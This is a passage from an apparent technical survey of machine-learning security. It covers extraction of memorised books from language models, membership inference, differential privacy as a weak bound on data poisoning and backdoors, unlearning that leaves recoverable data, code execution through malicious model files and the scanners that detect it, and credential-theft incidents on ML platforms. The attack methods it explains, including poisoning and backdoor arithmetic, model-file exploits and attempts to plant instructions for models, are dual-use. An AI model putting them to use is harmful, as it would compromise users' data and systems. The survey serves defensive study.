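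A model has memorised a record if someone can reconstruct the record by examining the model in any way. In extraction, an attacker gets the model to output the record. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and works out whether it was in the training data. If every record in the dataset came from a fraud victim, a positive answer would reveal that the person in the record was a victim.

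### Novels in the weights

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They used 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers had trained on. Building on extraction methods that go back to work by Nicholas Carlini and others in 2021, they took passages of 100 tokens, starting a new one every ten characters. They then calculated how likely each model was to continue the first 50 tokens of a passage with exactly the next 50. For a passage $z$, this probability is

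$$p_z = \prod_{t=51}^{100} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

The threshold for extraction was a 0.1% probability of generating all 50 correct tokens. This is stricter than it looks, because a model must give those tokens an average probability of about 87% each to reach it.

The table shows how much of two novels three of the models could reproduce in pieces, at different minimum probabilities.

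| Model | Novel | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
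| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised little of most of the 200 books they tested, including *Sandman Slim*. But when they gave it the opening words of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output, adding only the chapter headings, it produced nearly the whole 304-page book. The similarity to the original was 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. On average, the model had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages in Books3, so a low average is a poor guide to how much of any particular record can be extracted.

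In control tests on four books published after Llama 3.1's training data ended, the method found only copyright notices and popular quotations, so lucky guessing is unlikely to explain the extractions. Tests with shorter passages are less reliable. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on ten-token continuations from Wikipedia. The model reproduced continuations from outside its training data about 24% as often as those from inside, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were false positives.

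Results for a famous novel are a poor guide to whether a model will memorise a private message. The novel's text appears on many websites, and repetition makes memorisation more likely, whereas a customer's message may be in the dataset only once. Training choices also affect memorisation. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce 49.1% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 3.9% and 5.8% for two models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) mentions earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences, but these are averages for particular models, datasets and methods. If even the lowest figure applied to a million fraud reports, the model would have memorised a thousand of them.

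Keeping the weights secret doesn't always prevent extraction. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested commercial services in August and September 2025. They recovered 76.8% of the same *Harry Potter* novel from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3, without bypassing any safeguards. Most of their experiments on other books recovered 10% or less. The fraud filter is less exposed to outsiders because it returns a verdict instead of text. Someone with its weights could try to extract more training data, but might find little if fine-tuning taught the model to predict only the labels.

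The law may also come to treat some model weights as a copy of their training data. A German court ruled in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that text memorised in a model can be an infringing copy, although the ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote about it. *Hard to Forget* (2021) cites a similar argument from privacy law that a model could count as personal data.

### Testing whether a record was in the training data

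A model usually predicts a text slightly better if the text was in its training data, but some texts are easy to predict anyway. In a strong membership inference attack, the attacker therefore trains many reference models, some with the text and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles more.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models to test a membership inference attack, which tries to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters and were trained on C4, a public collection of web text. For each target model, they trained 128 reference models on random halves of a pool of examples. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack scores a random training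 record higher than a random record from outside the training data. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

In ordinary training, with one pass over a dataset of normal size, AUC was highest for a model with 85 million parameters, at 0.699, and was only 0.553 for the largest model. Increasing the number of reference models from 128 to 256 barely raised AUC. Repeated training raised it more, to 0.797 for a 140-million-parameter model after ten passes over the same data.

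Of the 1,000 records that the attack most strongly identified as training data for a 140-million-parameter model, 713 were training data. Half of the pool was training data, so a random selection of 1,000 would have included about 500 training records. An attacker who initially gave a record a 1% chance of being in the dataset could raise that estimate only to about 2.4% on evidence of this strength. None of the 713 was practical to extract, because even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

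These results are fairly reassuring about pretraining, at least for small models, because few attackers could afford to train 128 reference models. They are also more reliable than many earlier results. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that many published tests took their training and non-training records from subtly different sources. Methods that did not use the model at all could beat the published attacks on those tests by detecting the differences between sources. Hayes and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly splitting a single pool of records into training and non-training sets.

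Fine-tuning appears to be riskier. In *JUMP*, Jun and No (2026) attacked two fine-tuned diffusion language models, which fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. When they could compare each model with its version before fine-tuning, the average AUC was 0.902 for one and 0.942 for the other. Without that version, the averages were 0.609 and 0.638. The fraud filter is a different kind of model, but the company downloaded its base model from a public site, so an attacker who obtained the filter's weights could make the same comparison.

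### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let $M$ be a training procedure that includes some randomness. It is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Someone who examines the model can learn little more about a record than if it had been left out of the dataset. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for cases in which the guarantee fails. At $\varepsilon = 2$, one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^2$, or about 7.4, apart from $\delta$. A formula in Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, then implies that an attacker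 who starts with even odds on whether a record was in the dataset can be right at most 88% of the time, and real attacks may do much worse.

The usual method of training with differential privacy calculates how each example would change the weights and caps the size of that change. It then adds random noise to the combined change from each batch. Google used this method to train VaultGemma, an open model with 1 billion parameters, from scratch on the 13-trillion-token dataset it had used for an earlier Gemma model. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a privacy guarantee of $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. Google tested about a million training samples and found no exact or near-exact memorisation, whereas every ordinary Gemma model showed some.

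The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to a whole document or person. A long document may fill several sequences, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. The guarantee is therefore weaker for someone whose details appear in many sequences.

VaultGemma is also much less capable than an ordinary model of its size. The table compares it with Gemma 3 1B and GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

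| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |

Google says VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. This lag may be partly due to its design and training recipe, which are older than Gemma 3's. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that VaultGemma also makes more factual errors, with an average factual accuracy score of 39.5% on science topics, against 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B.

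The messaging company could use differential privacy only for fine-tuning. This would protect its users' reports but not the personal data in the base model's pretraining text. The VaultGemma team warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security. The approach could still be sensible for the company, because it is responsible for the reports and can't retrain the base model. The company would do better to define the guarantee per user than per report, since some users report many messages.

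### A weak limit on poisoning

A training method that limits the effect of every record also limits the effect of a poisoned one. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) proposed differential privacy as a defence for this reason. But the limit applies to each record separately, and the factors multiply. If an attacker changes $k$ records, the probability of any result can grow by a factor of $e^{k\varepsilon}$, plus a term for $\delta$.

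Suppose training on clean data would produce a model with the attacker's backdoor once in a million runs. The table gives the highest probability that the guarantee allows at $\varepsilon = 2$, ignoring $\delta$.

| Poisoned records | Highest probability of a backdoored model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007% |
| 3 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 2.2% |
| 6 | 16% |
| 7 or more | No limit |

For 250 poisoned records, which were enough in the gibberish experiments, the factor is $e^{500}$, or about $10^{217}$. The guarantee is useless here because no probability can exceed 1. Limiting the combined effect of 250 records to what $\varepsilon = 2$ allows for one record would require $\varepsilon = 0.008$, and therefore far more noise. The voting scheme described earlier works better against large attacks because each poisoned record can change at most one vote.

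Poisoning can fail even when the guarantee is too weak to be useful. Ma and colleagues found that their attacks did less damage than the theory allowed. The training method's cap on each example's influence also weakens many known attacks, although Jagielski and colleagues designed poisoned examples that worked better against it. Differential privacy may therefore help against poisoning in practice, but a developer can't use the formula to prove that it will.

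### Deleting a record from a model

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, lets people ask a company to erase their data. As with poisoned records, deleting a message from the database doesn't remove it from the weights, so the company has to retrain the model without it.

The fraud filter is retrained weekly, so a report deleted on Thursday has no effect on that weekend's model. But the company will want to keep earlier models in case it has to undo a bad release, and those may still contain the report. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) found that an attacker with both the old and the new model could recover more of the deleted text than one with only the old model, and more than twice as much on some measures. Honouring a deletion request may therefore mean destroying old checkpoints that the security team would like to keep.

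Retraining a large model for every request would cost too much, so researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that adjust the existing weights instead. A common approach runs training in reverse on the unwanted records, making the correct answers less likely.

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested five unlearning methods. They invented 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to memorise these details. They then applied each method to some of the records and, with full access to the weights, tried to recover the information.

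One unlearning method left a model producing only nonsense when asked for a postcode, yet auditors recovered nearly 97% of the postcode information. The method had made the correct characters so unlikely that they stood out at the bottom of the model's ranking. The test covered only five people, so the exact percentage matters less than the comparison with a model retrained without the records, from which the same procedure recovered nothing beyond chance. Another method taught the model to answer that it didn't know. On birth years, that method's score for forgetting fell from 82% to 3% once the auditors ruled out such answers. Negative preference optimisation held up better under audit, but it had removed less information to begin with and still left traces.

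Attackers may be able to recover training data without access to the model's weights. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) made a 3-billion-parameter model unlearn facts about invented authors. Four methods did well on the standard measure of forgetting, which uses straightforward questions. Adversarial questions still drew out the facts in 72.8% to 84.3% of tests, compared with 87.5% before unlearning. These figures are rough because the tests covered only two invented authors and the language model that judged the answers agreed with human checkers in only seven of ten cases. Even so, the recovery rates are far too high for a company to tell a customer that the data is gone.

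Agents may also keep information outside the model, in memory files or search indexes. In the survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude that testing the model alone can't establish that information has disappeared from the whole system, or that it won't return after an update.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) judged current unlearning methods not yet "ready for prime time" for removing the effects of poisoned records, with little advantage over retraining. But retraining works only if the company has found every poisoned record, because any it missed will put the backdoor into the new model as well, as Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion*.

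## Security tests of model files and the software that loads them

Opening some model files runs a program that the file's author chose, so an attacker could run code on the messaging company's machines without putting a backdoor in the weights. The company has to open the base model's file before it can test or fine-tune the model. On the server that retrains the filter every Sunday, the program would have the same access as the training job.

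### Why loading a file can run a program

A model in use is a collection of Python objects in the computer's memory: layers, settings and large tables of numbers. Saving the model turns these objects into a sequence of bytes, which is called serialization. Loading it rebuilds the objects from those bytes.

Python's built-in format, pickle, stores instructions for rebuilding saved objects, which Python follows in order. Most are harmless, such as creating a list or adding a number to it. But rebuilding a model layer requires the layer's code, so pickle also has instructions that import a named function or class from a library and call it with values from the file. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the risky instructions into those that import something, those that call it and those that alter existing objects. A malicious file can use them to call a function that starts other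 programs. Python makes this call while loading the file, so loading it just to see what it contains runs the attacker's program.

Safetensors and GGUF files contain only numbers and metadata, such as the name and shape of each table, so the loader copies the numbers into memory without following any instructions from the file. Other formats fall between these two and formats that contain instructions for the loader to follow.

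| Format or setting | What the file contains | Can its author run code on the user's machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted pickle (PyTorch, scikit-learn, XGBoost) | Instructions for rebuilding objects | Yes, by design |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | A graph of operations, plus weights | Yes, by design |
| Keras safe mode; Skops | A text description of the model, plus weights | Not intended, but possible through flaws |
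| PyTorch weights-only mode | Pickle limited to numbers and simple types | Not intended |
| ONNX | A graph limited to a fixed set of operations, plus weights | Unlikely |
| Safetensors, GGUF | Numbers and metadata | Not through the format itself |

Even if a model file contains only numbers, the library that loads it may have a bug, and a malicious configuration file can make some libraries run code. The model also needs code that defines its layers. For common designs, this code is part of an established library, but new designs often come with their own code. Hugging Face's library runs such code if the user turns on an option called `trust_remote_code`. The code then has the same rights as any other Python program on the machine.

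Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found custom loading code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories (1.74%). Four scanners for malware or unsafe model files reported nothing in the parts of this code that run on loading, but this is weak evidence that the code is safe, because the scanners mainly examine serialized models, not the Python files stored beside them. Bandit, a general code analyser, raised warnings in 7.7% of the repositories, but most concerned poor programming habits rather than attacks.

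### Settings advertised as safe

In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues examined five frameworks (TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost) and five model-sharing hubs (Hugging Face, Kaggle Models, TensorFlow Hub, Keras Hub and PyTorch Hub). They compared the promises made in the documentation, then searched by hand for flaws in loading methods that were advertised as secure and could still restore a complete model from one file.

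Keras's safe mode and Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models, both describe the model in JSON, a plain-text data format, instead of using pickle. JSON contains no instructions, but the loader still has to turn the description into working objects. If it doesn't check carefully that the file specifies only permitted objects, a malicious file can run code much as it could with pickle.

The team found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a model file run any code the attacker wanted. The flaws received seven entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, because one of the Keras flaws got two. The table summarises the flaws and gives their severity scores out of 10.

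| Software | Flaw | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras | The loader accepted functions from outside Keras as layers | 7.3 | Version 3.9 allows only trusted modules |
| Keras | A file could misuse Keras's own functions, even to turn safe mode off | 8.6 | Stricter checks and a list of blocked functions |
| Keras | Safe mode silently did nothing for an older file format | 7.3 | Version 3.11.3 extends it to that format |
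| Skops | The security check overlooked part of what a file asked for | 8.7 | Version 0.12.0 checks that part too |
| Skops | The check and the loader relied on different parts of the description | 8.7 | Version 0.12.0 requires them to match |
| Skops | A documentation tool silently switched to a pickle-based loader | 8.4 | Version 0.13.0 asks for permission first |

Before this work, the CVE catalogue had no entries for safe mode or the current Keras format and only one for Skops, evidently because few people had looked for vulnerabilities in them.

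When the team reported the third Keras flaw, Google's security team declined to fix it and said it no longer treated safe mode as a security boundary. It said, "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code." The Keras developers fixed the flaw anyway. Both responses are reasonable, since a protection can be worth repairing even if nobody should rely on it alone.

Digregorio and colleagues argue that security depends more on how much a format can express than on the choice between JSON and pickle. XGBoost's JSON format supports their argument, because the library already contains the code for the one general kind of model it makes and the file only has to fill in the details. ONNX restricts a model to a fixed set of operations, which makes attacks harder but leaves some models unsupported.

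### Hugging Face's "Safe" label

Of the five hubs, only Hugging Face documented any scanning of uploaded models. Several weeks after the six flaws became public, the team uploaded an exploit for each, with Hugging Face's permission. Hugging Face labelled three of the files "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and the sixth got no label because one scanner never finished. None of the scanners supported the format of the two "Safe" files, so "Safe" meant only that no scanner had found a problem.

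The team also uploaded four harmless Keras models. Hugging Face labelled two of them "Unsafe" because they contained a custom function, even though it did nothing. The site shows the most severe result from any of its scanners, so one scanner can catch what another misses, but a false alarm from any scanner also reaches the user. Both misses and false alarms occurred in these tests, but there were too few uploads to estimate how common either is.

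### What users believe

The same paper includes a survey of 62 people, 53 of whom had loaded or shared models. Participants weren't told that the survey was about security, to avoid prompting answers about it. They rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be running short pieces of code that loaded a shared model, and explained any discomfort.

| Setting | Average comfort | Worried about code execution |
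|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights-only mode off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights-only mode on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Four of the nine cybersecurity specialists still worried with safe mode on, compared with only four of the other 44 participants. Thirty-nine of the 53 participants said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with scanners.

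Participants were right that safe mode reduces the risk, but they were wrong to stop worrying about code execution almost entirely. The setting's name probably encouraged this. PyTorch's more neutrally named setting changed opinions less, although it also requires users to get the model's code separately, which may have worried some of them. Participants came from social media and the researchers' personal contacts, so the percentages may not hold for practitioners in general. The survey also measured comfort with example code rather than what people do at work.

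### Watching a model load and run

A file scanner examines a model without running it, usually by looking for functions or patterns that its rules list as dangerous. This is quick, but someone has to write rules for each format and update them when new attacks appear. Attackers can also evade these scanners.

*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) presents RE-MOAT, a tool that runs a model in an isolated environment and records its system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open a file, contact a server or start a program. Models that run in the same framework behave alike because the framework carries out most of the operations, whereas ordinary programs vary too much for anyone to list everything they might legitimately do. For example, an image classifier and a language model both read their own files,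 reserve memory and calculate, and neither needs to contact a server while loading from a local disk.

The team observed 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face. From these they compiled lists of expected actions, one for each combination of framework and phase, such as loading a PyTorch model or making predictions with a Keras model. Each list has 4 to 21 entries, and RE-MOAT reports any action that isn't on it.

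The first test of RE-MOAT used 31 exploits. Of these, 23 used eight published vulnerabilities, and four used a Keras flaw that was not yet public. The last four came from earlier work that abused legitimate TensorFlow operations during prediction. RE-MOAT detected all 31 without any rules written for them. This is good evidence that the tool doesn't need information about how an attack gets in. But most of the exploits had the same few purposes, such as stealing a file or gaining remote access, so they are less varied than one would expect of 31 exploits.

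Next, the team used RE-MOAT to check 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face repositories last updated in 2025, loading the models without running predictions. RE-MOAT flagged 23 files, and manual inspection confirmed that all were malicious. The team didn't inspect the files RE-MOAT passed, so this test doesn't measure the rate of missed attacks.

### When is a file malicious?

That rate comes from a comparison of RE-MOAT with five other tools on 334 pickle-based models from an earlier study. The results depend heavily on what counts as malicious. Under the earlier study's definition, 80 of the models were malicious, but 18 of those only print a message or do something equally harmless, and three others can't do any damage as they stand, for example because they try to run a script that isn't there. Because RE-MOAT is meant to detect harm to the computer, the team relabelled these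 21 as benign and reported results for both sets of labels.

| Tool | False alarms, earlier labels | Missed, earlier labels | False alarms, new labels | Missed, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 6.3% | 8.8% | 12.7% | 8.5% |
| ModelTracer | 0.4% | 47.5% | 0.4% | 28.8% |
| PickleBall | 20.5% | 0% | 26.5% | 0% |
| PyTorch weights-only mode | 37.8% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Fickling | 37.8% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
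| RE-MOAT | 0% | 26.2% | 0% | 0% |

RE-MOAT makes no mistakes under the new labels but misses 21 of 80 under the earlier ones. Its designers chose the definition that suits it, but their choice is defensible because a printed message harms nobody. A company might still reasonably want to reject any model file that runs unexpected code, even a demonstration, and the earlier labels are the better guide for that.

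PickleBall and PyTorch's weights-only mode are restricted loaders rather than scanners. They block any file that uses operations outside a permitted list, so their false alarms are harmless models that won't load. PyTorch designed weights-only mode to reject files that contain a complete model, so counting every rejection as an error is a little harsh. But users who need one of those models still can't load it, and many will turn the protection off.

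RE-MOAT can analyse a model only if the right software is installed, so the team left out about 12% of the files from Hugging Face. It also has no defences against a model designed to deceive this kind of monitoring, although the team knew of no such model in circulation.

### False alarms and fresh uploads

As in the search for edited weights, false alarms can far outnumber correct detections. If the 23 malicious files were the only ones among the 77,974, a scanner with ModelScan's false alarm rate of 6.3% would flag about 4,900 harmless files, or more than 200 for every malicious one. Reviewers who see that many false alarms are likely to start ignoring the scanner's warnings.

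Qin and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms by checking how a file uses a suspicious function. Many harmless image-recognition models use a function that attackers also use, and scanners that judge by the function's name flag them all. Their scanner, DITTO, traces the file's pickle instructions without carrying out the risky ones, then has a language model judge whether the trace looks like normal loading. On 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, it caught every malicious one, with a false alarm rate of 0.7%. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, also caught all the malicious files it could read but flagged 28.7% of the harmless ones.

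DITTO's results depend on which language model makes the judgement. With GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mainly demonstrations that did no real harm. The same disagreement about what counts as malicious changed RE-MOAT's score. Attackers might also try to mislead the language model, and the team has run only preliminary tests of this.

Test collections may make file scanners look better than they are in practice, because developers have had time to write rules for well-known samples. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) instead scanned 145,000 new models uploaded to Hugging Face, ModelScope and Kaggle between March 25 and May 5, 2026. They found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. Their tool, ModelShield, also monitors system calls and traces each one to the model operation that caused it.

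| Scanner | Share of the 41 malicious models detected |
|---|---|
| ModelScan | 29% |
| PickleScan | 56% |
| Fickling | 80% |
| ModelAudit | 93% |

ModelScan had missed less than 9% of the malicious files in the older collections, but it missed 71% of the 41 malicious models that ModelShield found. This comparison favours ModelShield because it leaves out any malicious models that only another scanner could detect. Ali and Case also tested 29 published ways of evading scanners. ModelShield detected all 29, and no existing scanner did. ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, which is slow for a scanner but practical for a hub.

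### How common are unsafe and malicious files?

The most recent measurement of unsafe formats, by Qin and colleagues, covers 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle-based models, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. A repository can offer the same weights in two formats, so the share that offers only pickle may be lower. According to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), monthly downloads from repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025.

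Hugging Face's scan results were available for 8,859 of the pickle files in the popular repositories. Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 of these "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious.

Counts of flagged models are a poor measure of malware. By April 2025, the security company Protect AI had reported unsafe or suspicious features in 51,700 of 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories, or 3.7%. Confirmed malicious files are about 100 times rarer, at 23 of 77,974 (0.03%) in the RE-MOAT scan and 41 of about 105,000 Hugging Face models (0.04%) in the ModelShield scan. The studies counted different things over different periods, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

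Files meant to do harm are rarer still. Ali and Case describe only two of their 41 malicious models as real-world malware. One gave an attacker remote control of the victim's machine and had 108 downloads before ModelShield detected it three days after its upload. The other collected information about the machine and sent it out. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a very similar, possibly identical case in which the files also read sensitive data. Hugging Face had flagged those files as unsafe, but anyone could still download them.

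It can be hard to tell malware from a test, because a researcher's trial and a criminal's may look the same in the file. Either one runs on the victim's machine. The repository in that report had "test" in its name, yet its files sent real data to outside servers. In an earlier case, researchers at the security company ReversingLabs found two models with malicious code that Hugging Face's scanners had missed. According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, the model they examined looked like a trial run of a new technique.

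*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) reports that 3,757 (22.1%) of 16,977 models flagged in Protect AI's database are mentioned in public code on GitHub. The most-mentioned model is a test model that Hugging Face itself published, so a mention does not necessarily mean that anyone was harmed.

Their findings on how programs load these models are more worrying. In a smaller sample, they found 533 places where code loaded a flagged file in a way that could trigger the reported weakness. The loading function offered no safeguard in 272 of these, and the developer had left out or turned off an available one in the other 261. Leaving it out is dangerous only if the installed version doesn't turn it on by default, so some of these programs may be safe. But none of the recurring usage patterns they identified included a check of the model's origin or hash.

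### Flaws that patches can fix

The flaws in Keras and Skops are ordinary software bugs, and companies can protect themselves by installing the corrected versions, but many are slow to do so. After Keras released a fix for the first flaw, versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer ones, according to Digregorio and colleagues. Old models sometimes need old software, which gives companies a reason to keep it.

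Updating a loader does not remove a backdoor from a model. RE-MOAT's threat model excludes attacks on a model's predictions, and the other tools in these tests also look for harmful code rather than harmful training. The Lazarus edit described earlier changes only the weights of a few neurons. An attacker could save the edited weights in safetensors, and the file would load without running any code or making an unexpected system call, but the model would still contain the backdoor when an agent read the trigger.

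## Attacks on machine learning platforms and supply chains in use

An attacker who can log in as one of the messaging company's data scientists can use the training platform's ordinary functions to download the fraud filter, copy the user reports or change their labels before the Sunday job runs. None of this requires a malicious model file or a thousand fake accounts.

### What a stolen login allows

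X-Force Red, an IBM team that simulates attacks, tested attacks on three commercial machine learning platforms. *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, by Hawkins and Thompson, describes a different route into each. On Azure Machine Learning, the attacker tricks a data scientist into approving a login, then downloads the models that person can access. On BigML, the attacker finds an access key that a developer left in public source code and uses it to copy private datasets. On Google Cloud's Vertex AI, the attacker starts with malware on one employee's computer, moves through the company network to a machine learning engineer's workstation, and uses the engineer's access token to export models.

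The team's white paper also demonstrates data poisoning on such platforms. *Towards Secure MLOps*, a survey of attacks by Patel, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), summarises the IBM work as showing that all three platforms are vulnerable to poisoning and theft by someone with valid credentials. "Vulnerable" is slightly misleading, because these attacks use an account's authorised access rather than a flaw that the platform's maker could patch. Stealing a model requires only permission to read it, while poisoning requires permission to change a dataset, which a company can give to far fewer people.

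Hawkins and Thompson found a lack of public rules for detecting this kind of misuse, and released a tool that lets defenders rehearse the attacks. Their tests begin with a credential the attacker already has, so a company has to look at incidents to learn how often anyone steals one.

### Cryptocurrency miners on Ray clusters

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads training and other heavy computation over many machines. Anyone who can reach its control panel can run any command by submitting it as a job. According to its documentation, Ray should be kept inside a protected network, but many users put the panel on the open internet, sometimes by following published set-up guides.

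In late 2023, researchers reported five vulnerabilities to Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray. Anyscale fixed four and disputed the fifth, a missing permission check on jobs, because it considered the omission part of Ray's design. Many vulnerability scanners skip disputed entries, so security teams that relied on those scanners got no warning.

Oligo Security, which discovered the attacks and named them ShadowRay, found hundreds of compromised clusters. Most contained cryptocurrency miners or gave an attacker remote control. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024. The job histories showed attackers copying password hashes. The machines also exposed database passwords and access tokens for several services, including Hugging Face tokens that would have let an attacker overwrite a company's published models. Oligo warns that intruders could have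 tampered with models during training, but describes no case of this.

Accounts of the losses differ. Patel and colleagues write that the attackers could "exfiltrate more than $1 billion worth of data". Oligo's own figure of almost a billion dollars is for the machines and computing power that might have been compromised, and The Record reported it that way too. At the highest price Oligo quotes, $858,480 a year to rent one machine from Amazon, a billion dollars would pay for about 1,200 machines for a year. Oligo put no value on stolen data, so Patel and colleagues appear to have misread its figure.

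*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes renewed attacks by new attackers using the same weakness. By then, more than 230,000 Ray servers were visible on the internet, up from a few thousand, though some were decoys set up by researchers. The attackers mined cryptocurrency, used captured clusters to find further victims, and shut down rival gangs' miners to take over the processors. They also stole credentials for a production database. One compromised server was connected to a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the archive was exposed, but not that anyone took or changed it.

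### Gateways full of keys

An AI gateway is a server between a company's applications and the model services it pays for. It holds the keys to those services so that each application doesn't need its own. In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) published its investigations of three break-ins, one at a gateway and two at related systems.

The gateway ran LiteLLM, a popular open-source program. The attackers probably got in through known flaws in a version exposed to the internet. They collected keys and passwords from the running program, used one of the passwords to copy more keys from the program's database, installed a cryptocurrency miner and set up a way to regain access.

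The second victim used RAGFlow, which finds passages in a company's documents for a model to use in its answers. The attackers altered the application's code so that it sent them each new model-service key that someone entered. They did not install a miner. Microsoft is confident that they got in through the exposed application but is not sure which flaw they used.

The third system was Kestra, which automates sequences of tasks. The attackers bypassed its login, ran their own commands as a workflow, read settings from neighbouring programs and started mining.

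RAGFlow is the most relevant of these cases to the risk of altered data. Attackers who could rewrite the application might well have been able to change the documents too, which would have changed the model's answers without any training. However, Microsoft describes the attackers as seeking keys.

The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the internet, 294 of which accepted an example administrator key. Wiz also ran decoy AI services for 90 days. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the decoys attracted credential theft, mining, and attempts to run commands and plant instructions for models. Decoys like these are a poor test for poisoning, because an attacker gains nothing by corrupting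 the training data of a model that nobody uses.

### Malicious updates from real projects

LiteLLM's users were also exposed to attacks on the program itself. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) traces the second such attack of the year to May, when the project accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. Staff noticed and removed the file but didn't revoke the key. In October, an attacker used the key to get control of LiteLLM's source repositories and then released a version of the program that stole credentials.

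The malicious version stayed on the Python Package Index, the main public library of Python packages, for about two hours. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads in that time. Some were probably repeats by automated builds, so the number of victims may be much lower. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon credentials gave access to. Criminals use such accounts to run models at the owner's expense. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin wrote.

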